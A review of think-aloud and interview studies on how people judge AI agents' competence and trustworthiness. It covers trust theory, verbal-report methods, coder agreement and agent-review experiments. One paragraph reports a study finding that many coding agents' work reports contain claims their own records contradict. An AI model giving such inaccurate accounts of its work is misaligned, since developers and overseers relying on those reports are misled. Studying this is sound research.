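# Think-aloud and interview studies of how people judge an AI agent's competence and trustworthiness

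## What these studies ask and the ideas they use

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that looks for ways to show people why an AI system produced an output or took an action. Some researchers in the field also study how people respond to AI agents, which are systems that choose their own actions to pursue a goal. They ask people to talk about what they see, either while watching an agent work or in an interview, to learn how people judge whether an agent is competent and when they would trust it with a decision.

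*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a study at Oregon State University in which a participant watches two computer players compete in a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In each round, a player can buy buildings that produce troops to attack the other side's base, or pylons that raise its income. After three rounds, the participant says what happened and why. A researcher then gives the participant the agent's explanation of the latest round, which shows actions the agent considered, and asks, "Would you allow the AI to make these decisions on your behalf?"

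People can often trust an AI agent only in some situations, so participants have to say which ones. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) give two examples in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. A test pilot must work out when a human should override an AI-powered aircraft, and someone caring for a grandparent from a distance must decide when to act immediately on a system's recommendation. An overall success rate isn't enough to make either decision. The caregiver is responsible for one particular grandparent on a particular evening, only she knows the grandparent's habits, and several different responses might turn out well.

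The player under review in the StarCraft game is a reinforcement learning agent, as are several other agents in this literature. Such an agent learns its strategy by trial and error instead of having a programmer write it down. It acts, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and over many repetitions adjusts its choices to collect more reward in the long run. This training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of the game. Dodge and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such agents choose actions. A model-free agent estimates the future reward from each action a it is considering in state s, written Q(s, a), and takes the action with the highest value. A model-based agent also predicts the state each action would lead to, then the states beyond that, building a tree of possible futures before it moves. In both cases a spectator sees only the moves, so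 a sensible early purchase of pylons may look wasteful until the income arrives.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers have to distinguish competence, trustworthiness, trust and reliance, which people often mix up in everyday speech. Competence is an agent's ability to do a stated task well in stated circumstances. Trustworthiness is broader and covers all the properties that make it right to rely on the agent for a given task, whatever anyone believes about it. Trust is a person's attitude that the agent will do what they need when they are vulnerable to its failure. This definition follows Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, published in *Human Factors*. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's output, which may be to follow, adapt, check or reject it.

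Trusting a system is different from relying on it. Suppose the caregiver's monitoring system has been right for two years, and tonight it indicates that her grandfather is only asleep. She trusts the system and believes he is asleep, but she asks a neighbour to check on him instead of relying on it, because she couldn't bear the consequences of a single mistake. Her brother thinks the system is poor and doesn't trust it, but when he gets the same all-clear in the middle of a shift, with no time to call anyone, he relies on it and keeps working.

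Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, say that people who trust a system highly may still do a task themselves when they see the risk as high, and that time pressure or social conformity can produce behaviour that looks like trust but isn't. Lee and See note that operators may trust automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A log of accepted recommendations is therefore weak evidence of trust, and people who say they trust a system may not use it when the risk is high or time is short.

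### Two accounts of trust

Many of the studies take their idea of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. In this model, that willingness depends partly on your general propensity to trust and partly on how you perceive the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that give the party influence in a particular domain, so a manager may trust a gifted analyst to work with figures but not to deal with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do you good, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity means that the party holds to principles you find acceptable. The paper illustrates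 all three with a mentor, who needs to know the profession, keep their word and care about the protégé, because a skilled and honest mentor might still use the protégé's admitted mistakes against them.

This account concerns relations in organisations with a party that seems to act of its own will. Benevolence is at best an awkward idea to apply to a game-playing program. Lee and See therefore translate the three perceptions into kinds of information about automation. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, and it corresponds to ability. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, and it takes the place of integrity. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it for that, and it corresponds to benevolence. People also infer one kind from another. A participant who sees the StarCraft agent win three rounds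 may conclude that it plans ahead, which is part of its process, though they have observed only its performance.

The two accounts also define trust differently. For Mayer and colleagues, trust is a readiness to take a risk, while for Lee and See it is an attitude that comes before that readiness and may never lead to action. An interviewer who follows Mayer and colleagues should ask what the person would hand over to the agent, and one who follows Lee and See should ask what the person expects of it. Both accounts require the person to have something to lose. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) studied a bird identification app, chosen because using it involves some vulnerability and positive expectations, so the users' attitude could properly be called trust even though the stakes are low. The StarCraft participant loses nothing if the agent plays badly, and has to imagine the risk that the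 words "on your behalf" suggest.

Lee and See focus less on how much people trust automation than on whether that trust matches what the automation can do. Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the agent's actual trustworthiness. Some papers, including *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), call trust warranted when the match is good. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

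Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to a particular moment, instead of to the whole. A person can trust an agent about the right amount on average and still not know which of its decisions to leave alone, so the test pilot needs specificity more than a good overall estimate.

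### How people infer trustworthiness from cues

People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, such as an output, an accuracy figure in a manual, a slow response, a company logo or a colleague's remark. Schlicker and colleagues describe this process in their trustworthiness assessment model, which they adapted from psychological theories of how people judge one another's personalities. In the model, how well perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness depends on four things. A cue must be relevant, meaning that it is actually related to the property being judged, and it must be available to the person. The person must then detect the cue, interpret it and give it the right weight. The model calls these last two steps, taken together, utilisation.

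An assessment can fail at any of these points. A human-like manner is easy to detect and often raises trust, but a designer can give it to any system, whatever its abilities. Details of the training data may be highly relevant, but users will miss them if they are behind a faint link. On utilisation, Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences with a system sway lay people more than the results of large-scale testing. This applies directly to studies in which participants judge an agent after a handful of rounds. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) distinguishes intrinsic cues, which come from the model or its development (outputs, performance metrics, explanations), from extrinsic cues, which come from social, organisational and industrial processes outside it.

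Cues can also be false. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 coding agents' reports on their own work with the records of that work. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. A developer who reads only the report relies on a cue that is available and easy to detect but may not deserve the weight it gets.

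In their model, Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness as the fit between a system's characteristics and one person's standards for a given task. A novice who wants a diagnostic system to do better than they would alone may rightly be content with 85% accuracy, while an expert with the same wish may need 95%. The system's characteristics can also differ between users, as when it recognises melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. Trustworthiness in this sense depends on who needs what from the system, but not on what anyone believes about it. A researcher who scores participants' trust as right or wrong must therefore first specify for which person and which task the system is being judged.

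The model is a conceptual proposal, and Schlicker and colleagues do not give a complete list of the cues people use. Researchers have to find out from intensive-care doctors or birdwatchers themselves which cues they attend to.

### Explanations and mental models

In this literature, an explanation is information shown to a person about why an agent produced an output or took an action. It may be a sentence, a chart of the values the agent gave to its options, or a diagram of the futures it predicted. According to Dodge and colleagues, its main purpose is to improve the person's mental model, which is their working idea of how the agent behaves and why. People build this model from experience and use it to predict what the agent will do next.

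Explanations do not always correct a mistaken mental model. Khanna and colleagues cite work by Tullio and others in which explanations cleared up some misconceptions but left the overall structure of people's mental models largely unchanged. People use mental models to predict what an agent will do, so researchers can test the models by asking for predictions. In an experiment in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants watched reinforcement learning agents play StarCraft II, with one of two kinds of explanation or with none, and then predicted the agent's next action in play they had not seen before. They also wrote their own explanations, which give some idea of what their mental models contained.

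### What people's own words can add

An accuracy score gives the share of test cases a system got right, and a rating scale records how much a person trusts it. Neither shows which cues the person used, how they interpreted them, or which decisions they would delegate and which they would keep. Schlicker and colleagues illustrate the problem with ratings through Alice and Bob, who both want an AI system to be fair. Alice means that it should treat everyone equally, while Bob means that people who contribute more should receive more, though he has never put this into words. If asked to rate a system's fairness from one to seven, they could choose the same number for incompatible reasons, and a follow-up question would reveal the disagreement.

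Qualitative studies, which analyze what people say and do rather than scores, are suited to finding such differences. They can reveal a standard or cue that no researcher had thought to put in a questionnaire. With small samples, they cannot establish how common that standard or cue is, or whether it changes what people do.

Researchers in explainable AI seldom test their methods with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these had a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. The team read the 253 papers and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included a test of a method with people, which is 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of all the papers found.

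The 0.7% is probably too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before one of a few set words, and "study" was not among them, so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". The total also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, which Suh and colleagues concede likely don't need broad testing with people. They reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also cite smaller surveys with higher figures. Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated with users, and Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. The true share is uncertain, but in all of these counts most papers did no testing with people.

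Tests with people don't always teach much about their judgement either. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report the number of participants. Many recruited college students, although the intended users of such methods may be pilots, doctors or security experts, and some relied on two or three specialists. Many evaluated the method only by asking participants whether they found it explainable, yes or no, or by comparing its explanation with an obviously worse one. A designer may not be able to tell from such results when a doctor would follow the system's advice.

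## How think-aloud sessions and interviews become evidence

Researchers turn what people say in a session into claims that others can check, and the steps are much the same for any agent. Suppose a team wants to know how dispatchers at a delivery company decide whether to trust an AI agent that plans drivers' routes.

The team first recruits people whose judgement it wants to understand. Experienced dispatchers will notice things that students would miss, but few companies will spare them for an hour, so the team may end up with only a dozen. Each session opens with a tutorial on how to read the agent's display, because the team could otherwise mistake confusion about the screen for distrust of the agent. The tutorial shouldn't mention how good the agent is, since the dispatchers are there to judge that for themselves.

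Each dispatcher then reviews ten planned routes and decides which ones to send to the drivers. The researcher reads everyone the same scripted prompts and says only "keep talking" if a dispatcher falls silent. The team records the screen as well as the voice so that they can later see which turn a remark like "that's an odd turn" refers to. They transcribe the recordings, split the transcripts into segments and sort these into categories, called codes, such as "doubts the agent's map". Two people code some of the material independently to check that they agree. The final report gives the codes, quotations that illustrate them and the exact prompts, which readers need to interpret the answers.

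### Four ways of recording a judgement

On the fourth route, one dispatcher sees the agent send a van the long way round and thinks it has made a mistake. On the sixth, she notices roadworks on the map and decides the agent had allowed for them. How much the team learns about this change of mind depends on the research method it uses.

In a concurrent think-aloud, a participant says what she is thinking while she works. If she becomes suspicious of the agent and then changes her mind, the recording contains both reactions, in order, next to the events that prompted them. The drawback is that people under a heavy mental load tend to stop talking or say less, as Ericsson and Simon (1980) note in *Verbal Reports as Data*.

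In a retrospective think-aloud, she reports her thoughts after the task instead of during it, perhaps while watching a recording of her screen. This suits work that involves talking to other people, such as phoning drivers. But by the time she reports, she knows about the roadworks and may have forgotten doubting the agent. Ericsson and Simon recommend asking about particular moments, straight after the task. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" leads people to piece together an answer from whatever they recall.

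In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks prepared questions and may follow up freely. The interview can bring out things that no set of ten routes would, such as the dispatcher's past experience with route planners or the deliveries she would never hand over. It records her opinion at one moment and her own account of how she reached it, so the team has to rely on that account for any change in her opinion.

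Finally, a researcher can sit beside her at work and watch which routes she checks, changes or sends. Bad routes have real consequences here, and the researcher sees what she relies on as well as what she says. But sending a route unchecked doesn't prove that she trusts the agent, since she may be rushing because three drivers are waiting. The researcher also can't arrange for the agent to make a mistake worth studying that day.

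Asking someone to think aloud at work could change the work. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give the example of a doctor who voices every possible diagnosis and frightens the patient. They suggest reproducing the task away from its usual setting, as the psychologist Adriaan de Groot did when he asked chess experts to think aloud while choosing a move in positions from unfamiliar games. Later research found that performance on this task correlated closely with tournament skill. No one has a comparable measure for trust in an agent, so researchers who move a judgement into the laboratory can be less sure that it is still the same judgement.

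### Voicing a thought and explaining it

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that researchers should treat spoken reports like any other data, and so need a theory of how people produce them. In their model, people can report what they are attending to at the moment, which they hold in short-term memory. They may have to do more or less work to put it into words, and Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation:

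- At Level 1, people say something that is already in verbal form, such as the digits in a piece of mental arithmetic.
- At Level 2, they put something non-verbal into words, such as the shape of a route on a map.
- At Level 3, they do further mental work before they speak. They may have to pick out one kind of thought, like a driver who calls out every hazard, or work out a reason for what they did.

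The model predicts that talking changes a person's thinking only when the instructions make them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored. Asking participants to explain why they did something may therefore change their thinking, while asking them just to say what they're thinking should not.

People easily slip from voicing their thoughts into explaining them. Ericsson and Simon (1998) say that the expectation of explaining oneself is deeply ingrained, especially in students, and they recommend warm-up tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone who thinks aloud properly during such a task produces fragments like "carry the 2" and "let's see", and rarely corrects them. A dispatcher who speaks in well-formed paragraphs about the agent's strengths is probably explaining herself to the researcher.

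Even a good recording is incomplete, because people don't report the steps by which they recognise something at once, and they report less of what practice has made automatic. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought a protocol (the record of what someone says) "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". An experienced dispatcher might reject a route at a glance and never mention the cue that made her reject it. The researcher can conclude that she used the cues she named, but can't rule out others.

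### Can people say why they judged as they did?

A harder objection to relying on the reasons people give comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked.

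Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly cause a judgement of that kind. For example, a fine knit is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on the table isn't. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other women, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgement.

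For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. The readers' reports were much less accurate for how much they themselves liked the applicant (−0.31), and for sympathy (0.14) and flexibility (0.11). The outsiders' guesses were about equally wrong on these. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is not evidence of insight into one's own mind if an outsider could have guessed just as accurately.

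A dispatcher who says she trusts a route-planning agent because it avoids traffic may only be describing what makes such agents trustworthy in general. If the order of the routes or a polished display had swayed her, she might never mention it. Researchers could ask the same question of dispatchers who have never seen the agent. If those dispatchers give the same reasons, the researchers have learned little from her interview about how she reached her judgement.

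Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses in their evidence. They chose their experiments largely because they expected people to be wrong, and the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that people might do better if someone interrupted them during a judgement. Critics later reanalysed the job-applicant data with different statistical tests and argued that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

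Ericsson and Simon reply that many of these experiments asked for information that was never in people's memory. A participant can't remember why she behaved differently from people in another experimental group, because she never made the comparison. Other experimenters asked how people would have reacted in different circumstances, or waited too long before asking. Reports people give as they act have been much more accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, participants stated their rule on each trial, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

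Sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than deciding whether to trust an agent, so that record may not apply to judgements of trust. But the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, how they feel about it and what they plan to do, which covers most of what a concurrent think-aloud collects. The team can therefore take the dispatcher's remark "this route looks wrong" as a sound report of her judgement at that moment, but should treat her explanation that the detour made her distrust the agent as a hypothesis.

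More recent evidence is more favorable to people's explanations. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer from the choices how each person had decided. Accuracy varied widely, but people were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* describes the same kind of check, in which a researcher infers from someone's choices between cars how much weight they give to price or horsepower, then compares this with the weights they report. Ten routes would probably provide too few choices for this calculation, so most interview studies can't check the reasons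 people give.

### Does talking change the judgement?

Researchers can test whether talking affects thinking by comparing people who talk during a task with people who do it in silence. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 such comparisons with almost 3,500 participants. The effect of thinking aloud on performance was statistically indistinguishable from zero (r = −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

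Ericsson was testing his own theory in this meta-analysis, and other experimenters have found that talking can hinder people on some tasks, such as recognising faces and solving puzzles that need a sudden insight. A larger problem for studies of trust is that the meta-analysis measured performance, such as how many answers people got right, so it can't show whether thinking aloud changes how much a dispatcher trusts the agent. It does give good reason to treat "say what you're thinking" and "explain why" as separate instructions.

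Asking people why they reached a judgement may improve the judgement that the researcher meant to record. Ericsson and Simon think that people who have to explain themselves adopt more orderly strategies, which are easier to communicate. They cite an experiment by Michelene Chi and others in which students prompted to explain material to themselves remembered and understood it better than a control group. Similarly, a dispatcher who has to justify her verdict on every route may check the map again and notice the roadworks that explain the agent's choice. A dispatcher doing the same job outside the study, with nobody asking for her reasons, may go on thinking the agent is broken.

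Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the study. If the team wants to help dispatchers assess the agent, the "why" question is part of the help. The After-Action Review for AI builds such questions into its procedure, so it is better suited to showing how well people can judge with a procedure than how they judge without one. A team that wants to describe ordinary judgement should ask its "why" questions after the task, or include a group that works in silence.

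### Codebooks and themes

Once a team has transcripts, it needs a codebook, which lists each code with a definition and usually an example. Some teams take their codes from a theory. They could use, for example, Lee and See's three kinds of information about automation (performance, process and purpose). Others draw their codes from the transcripts. Zhang, Kim and colleagues did this in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of how an AI system conducts interviews. Two researchers each read two full transcripts and drafted their own categories, then merged them into seven codes for what the system did in each turn, such as asking an open question or asking for more detail.

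The rules for borderline cases affect the results. In Zhang and colleagues' codebook, any turn with two or more questions counted as "stacked", even if one asked for more detail. Their count of requests for detail is therefore a minimum, which a reader couldn't tell from the totals alone.

In thematic analysis, researchers look for patterns that connect the coded segments. If the dispatchers' transcripts contain the codes "checks the map", "rings a driver" and "sends short routes unchecked", the team might propose the theme that dispatchers rely on the agent when they could catch a mistake in time. The team then rereads the transcripts for passages that don't fit, and revises or drops the theme if it finds any. A theme is a claim about how the dispatchers think, and another careful analyst might connect the same segments differently. Researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw or a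 normal part of interpretation, and their position affects how they view figures for agreement between analysts.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose two coders go through 20 segments and decide whether "doubts the agent's map" applies to each one.

| | Coder B applies the code | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A applies the code | 6 | 1 |
| Coder A does not | 1 | 12 |

Raw agreement is the share of segments on which the two coders made the same decision, (6 + 12) / 20, or 90%. This counts the 12 segments that neither coder picked, which may have been easy. The Jaccard index leaves those out and divides the number of segments both coders picked by the number at least one picked. That gives 6 / (6 + 1 + 1), or 75%.

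Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by luck. Each coder applied the code to 7 of the 20 segments, or 35%. If they had done so at random, they would both have applied it to 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of segments, and both have left it off 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25%. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of these, 54.5%. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

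κ = (0.90 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.78

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) cites a common convention in which agreement values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect".

The three measures differ more when a code is rare. If both coders had applied this code to one segment, and each had applied it to one more that the other had not, raw agreement would still be 90%, but the Jaccard index would fall to 33% and kappa to 0.44. A paper that reports only raw agreement can therefore make coding look more reliable than it is, particularly if most of its codes are rare.

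Something similar happened in *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), where two coders rated interview answers from one to five. The study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle rating scales. When rating relevance, the coders gave identical scores 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37 because almost every answer scored five, so the scores varied very little. When rating specificity, they gave identical scores only 53% of the time, but alpha was 0.65 because they were usually within a point of each other. The low alpha for relevance means that the scores can't separate more relevant answers from less relevant ones, not that the coders were careless.

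These agreement figures are meaningful only if the coders worked independently. According to the teaching guide *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, coders who build a codebook by discussing their disagreements can't measure agreement on the same segments, so they have to set aside fresh ones.

### Should every study report a figure?

In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) ask when it is appropriate to measure agreement between coders in research on human-computer interaction and computer-supported collaboration. They found such measures in only about one in nine qualitative papers from 2016 to 2018. They propose guidelines for reporting on reliability, which they intend as a starting point for discussion.

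The case for reporting an agreement figure is strongest when a paper counts things. If a team writes that dispatchers doubted the map 40 times, readers need to know whether another coder would have counted 40 or 25. A low figure can also reveal a vague definition early enough to fix it. But a high figure shows only that two people applied a code in the same way, and they could share a misunderstanding. A team that wants high agreement may also choose shallow codes, since it is easier to agree on whether a dispatcher mentioned the map than on whether she felt responsible for the driver. If a team is looking for new ideas in the transcripts, the coders' disagreements may be the most useful thing they produce.

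*Performing Rigor* (2026), which includes an analysis of 919 publications that cite McDonald and colleagues, warns that routine declarations about method can displace the interpretive work they are supposed to support. Reporting agreement figures can become a ritual, as can citing a paper to excuse their absence. Zhang and colleagues cite McDonald and colleagues to explain why they computed no agreement coefficient. Their two researchers each coded all 428 turns and settled every disagreement by discussion. They say that their percentages describe only these interviews and that the scarcity of follow-up questions shows a direction, not a precise proportion. That caution is fair, but their findings still rely heavily on percentages given to one decimal place, and a coefficient from the coding they did before discussion would have helped readers judge those percentages.

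### What 10 to 25 people can establish

Interviews take a lot of time, so samples are small. A small sample can still show that some people judge an agent in a particular way. If one dispatcher sends the agent's short routes unchecked and redraws its long ones, then not every dispatcher trusts or distrusts the agent as a whole.

A small sample will usually pick up common concerns but may well miss rare ones. If one dispatcher in five has a particular concern, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one who has it. If one in twenty has it, the chance is only 40% with ten dispatchers and 72% with 25. The chance of hearing about the concern is lower still, because someone may have it and never mention it.

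Counts from such samples are not population rates. Suppose 6 of 15 dispatchers say they would let the agent plan night deliveries. Even if the team had drawn them at random from all dispatchers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 16% to 68%. In practice they are volunteers from a few companies, and the interval doesn't account for that. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer may also not have asked some of the other nine this question. The study can therefore report that six of the fifteen said this, but it can't support the claim that 40% of dispatchers think so.

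Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Guven and colleagues had two groups of around twenty participants each, and note that they could have detected only a sizeable imbalance between the groups. A study of this size may therefore find no difference between experts and novices even if there is one.

### Language models as interviewers

Language models could make larger samples affordable by conducting the interviews. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students to a text-chat interview about seeking academic help, either with a trained but non-expert human or with a small language model. The model asked more than twice as many questions per interview and got about 65% more text in response. Coders found no detectable difference in how specific the answers were, but the study can't rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point on the five-point scale, so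 it doesn't show that the model was as good. *AInterviewer* (2026), an account of the same experiment, gives average scores of 3.8 for the human interviews and 3.5 for the model's.

On the first day, the model repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long, irrelevant passages. The team discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and revised the system, which left 41 interviews to analyse. Only students interviewed by the model skipped questions.

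Zhang and colleagues examined a voice system, built on a commercial OpenAI model, that interviewed 15 students about their use of AI. Only 21 of its 428 turns (4.9%) asked for an example or more detail. It was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns with a question had several, and students often answered only the first. It also treated pauses as the end of an answer and interrupted students. Interrupting would be especially damaging in a think-aloud, where a pause may mean the dispatcher is studying the map.

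The two systems differ too much for a direct comparison. Guven and colleagues gave theirs a fixed set of main questions and let it generate follow-ups, while Zhang and colleagues used a single short prompt to see what a researcher would get with little preparation. They describe their percentages as a snapshot of one model version, so a newer model or a better design might do better. Their students also said they felt less social pressure with the system and gave shallower answers. In research on trust in AI, a dispatcher's opinion of the AI interviewer could also easily affect what she tells it about the AI route planner.

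### Language models as coders

Language models have had mixed results in coding transcripts. In *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 repeat the manual coding of transcripts from physics education. After the team tuned the prompts and settings, kappa was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth. The models had more trouble with general ideas than with ones specific to physics. A team that tunes a model should measure agreement on transcripts it didn't use for tuning, because the result may otherwise overstate how well the model codes new ones.

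In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, ChatGPT reached a kappa of 0.46 on the main categories and 0.41 on the finer ones. RoBERTa, an older, smaller language model trained on labelled examples of the categories, reached 0.75 and 0.63. The paper also examines whether step-by-step feedback can improve ChatGPT's coding, so ChatGPT may be able to score higher than 0.46.

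Human coders don't agree perfectly either, so a model's agreement with them is easier to interpret alongside their agreement with each other. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), three people experienced in qualitative research rated excerpts from interviews, half of them with simulated participants. On whether the interviewer asked leading questions, alpha was 0.68 among the three people and 0.70 between their median rating and a language model's. On unclear questions, it was 0.62 and 0.60. By this measure, the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the task was to rate questions that appeared in the text, whereas coding a dispatcher's trust would require a model to interpret half-finished remarks about a map it may not be able to see.

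## Reviewing game and driving agents without a set procedure

People who review an agent without a set procedure have to decide where to look and how to interpret what they see. Researchers have studied how people do this with an agent that plays StarCraft, a tank in a much simpler game, and a simulated car. The StarCraft reviewers had only a recording to explore, the tank reviewers received explanations of the tank's moves, and the car reviewers could request clips of particular kinds of driving.

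### Searching a StarCraft match

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues asked 20 students to make sense of a StarCraft II player they believed was an AI. The students had played the game for an average of 93 hours casually and 47 competitively, and none studied computer science. They worked in pairs, which gave them a reason to talk, and watched a recording of a 16-minute match. They could pause, rewind, move around the map and open menus that listed what each side was building. Each pair also wrote down the "key decision points", meaning events critical to the outcome. Afterwards the researchers played back a video of the session and asked the students why they had paused or clicked where they did.

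The researchers couldn't find an AI that played well enough, so they used a match between two human professionals and hid the players' names. They told the students that the AI was unfinished and had flaws, and the students generally believed them. One student guessed that the player "must have been programmed to spam". The study can therefore show how people look for evidence about an agent, but not whether they judge a real one correctly.

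Penney and colleagues described the search using information foraging theory, which compares a person looking for information to an animal hunting for prey. Cues, such as movement on a small overview map, suggest where the information might be. People weigh what they expect to learn in each place against the effort of getting there. They have to guess at both, so an attractive cue can lead them to a place where they learn nothing useful.

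Earlier research had applied the theory to programmers looking for bugs, who have few routes to choose from but may have to follow one a long way. In StarCraft, most answers are only a few clicks away, but there are many places to click, and professional players regularly take several hundred actions a minute. By the time a student had checked one army, what they knew about the others was out of date. In the interviews, students explained 46% of their moves around the recording as general monitoring and another 21% as updating what they knew about something they had already seen.

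This helps to explain what they asked each other. Of their 202 questions, 148 (73%) were What questions, such as "So he just killed a scout right?" Only 21 were about why the player had or had not done something. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found Why questions in high demand.

Even basic facts about the match could take a lot of work to find. One student asked whether the human player was building anything new, and the pair visited seven places to find out, though a menu would have shown them in two clicks. Other students missed events and asked when they had happened. Students had little reason to ask why when the player did what they expected. Five of the ten pairs asked no Why questions, and students in two of those pairs described the play as "standard". About half of the Why questions followed a surprise. For example, one student noticed a large group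 of idle troops and asked, "Why didn't they send the big army they had?"

The set-up may have exaggerated the preference for What questions. A partner could see what happened on the screen but not the player's reasons, and Penney and colleagues concede that students may not have asked questions they thought their partner couldn't answer. Two pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, but What questions made up 73% of those from the other eight pairs too, so those two pairs don't account for the pattern. Professional commentators, whose job is to tell audiences what they want to know, also used about half their explanations in two other matches to answer What questions.

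Having to search also made students miss events they cared about. Eight of the ten pairs listed the building of new bases among the key decisions, since a new base brings in more resources and so more troops. Only one pair noted all eight new bases in the recording. The researchers could identify what had distracted the students in nine cases, and in eight of these it was troops that were fighting or might soon fight. One pair missed the last new base while following a group of units that one student described as "still just chilling".

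The amount happening on screen can't be the whole explanation, because some pairs missed a new base 90 seconds into the match, when there were only 13 objects in the game. The students also stopped noting scouting decisions once the fighting began, although both sides kept scouting. Someone who watches only the battles may credit a win to good fighting when it came from an earlier investment.

### Explaining each move in a simpler game

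For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built their own game so that every participant would consider the same decisions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the experiment more fully. In this four-towers game, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into quarters, and must attack an object in one of them. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when it or its friends do. Once it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

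The agent is model-free, but instead of making a single estimate of the future reward from each possible attack, it makes one for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or destruction of friendly ones. It then adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of kind c that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. The agent chooses the attack with the highest total across all kinds of reward, and the reward bars show the estimate for each kind. Suppose the agent values attacking a large fort at 90 and attacking a small one at 70. The bars might show that the 90 is 130 points from enemies minus 40 for later harm to friends, while the 70 is 80 minus 10. A viewer would learn that the agent attacks the large fort despite expecting more harm to its friends.

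The other explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the agent's input that most affect its estimates. The software changes one property of one object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and recalculates the estimate. The brightness of the object depends on the size of the change:

|Q_c(s′, a) − Q_c(s, a)|

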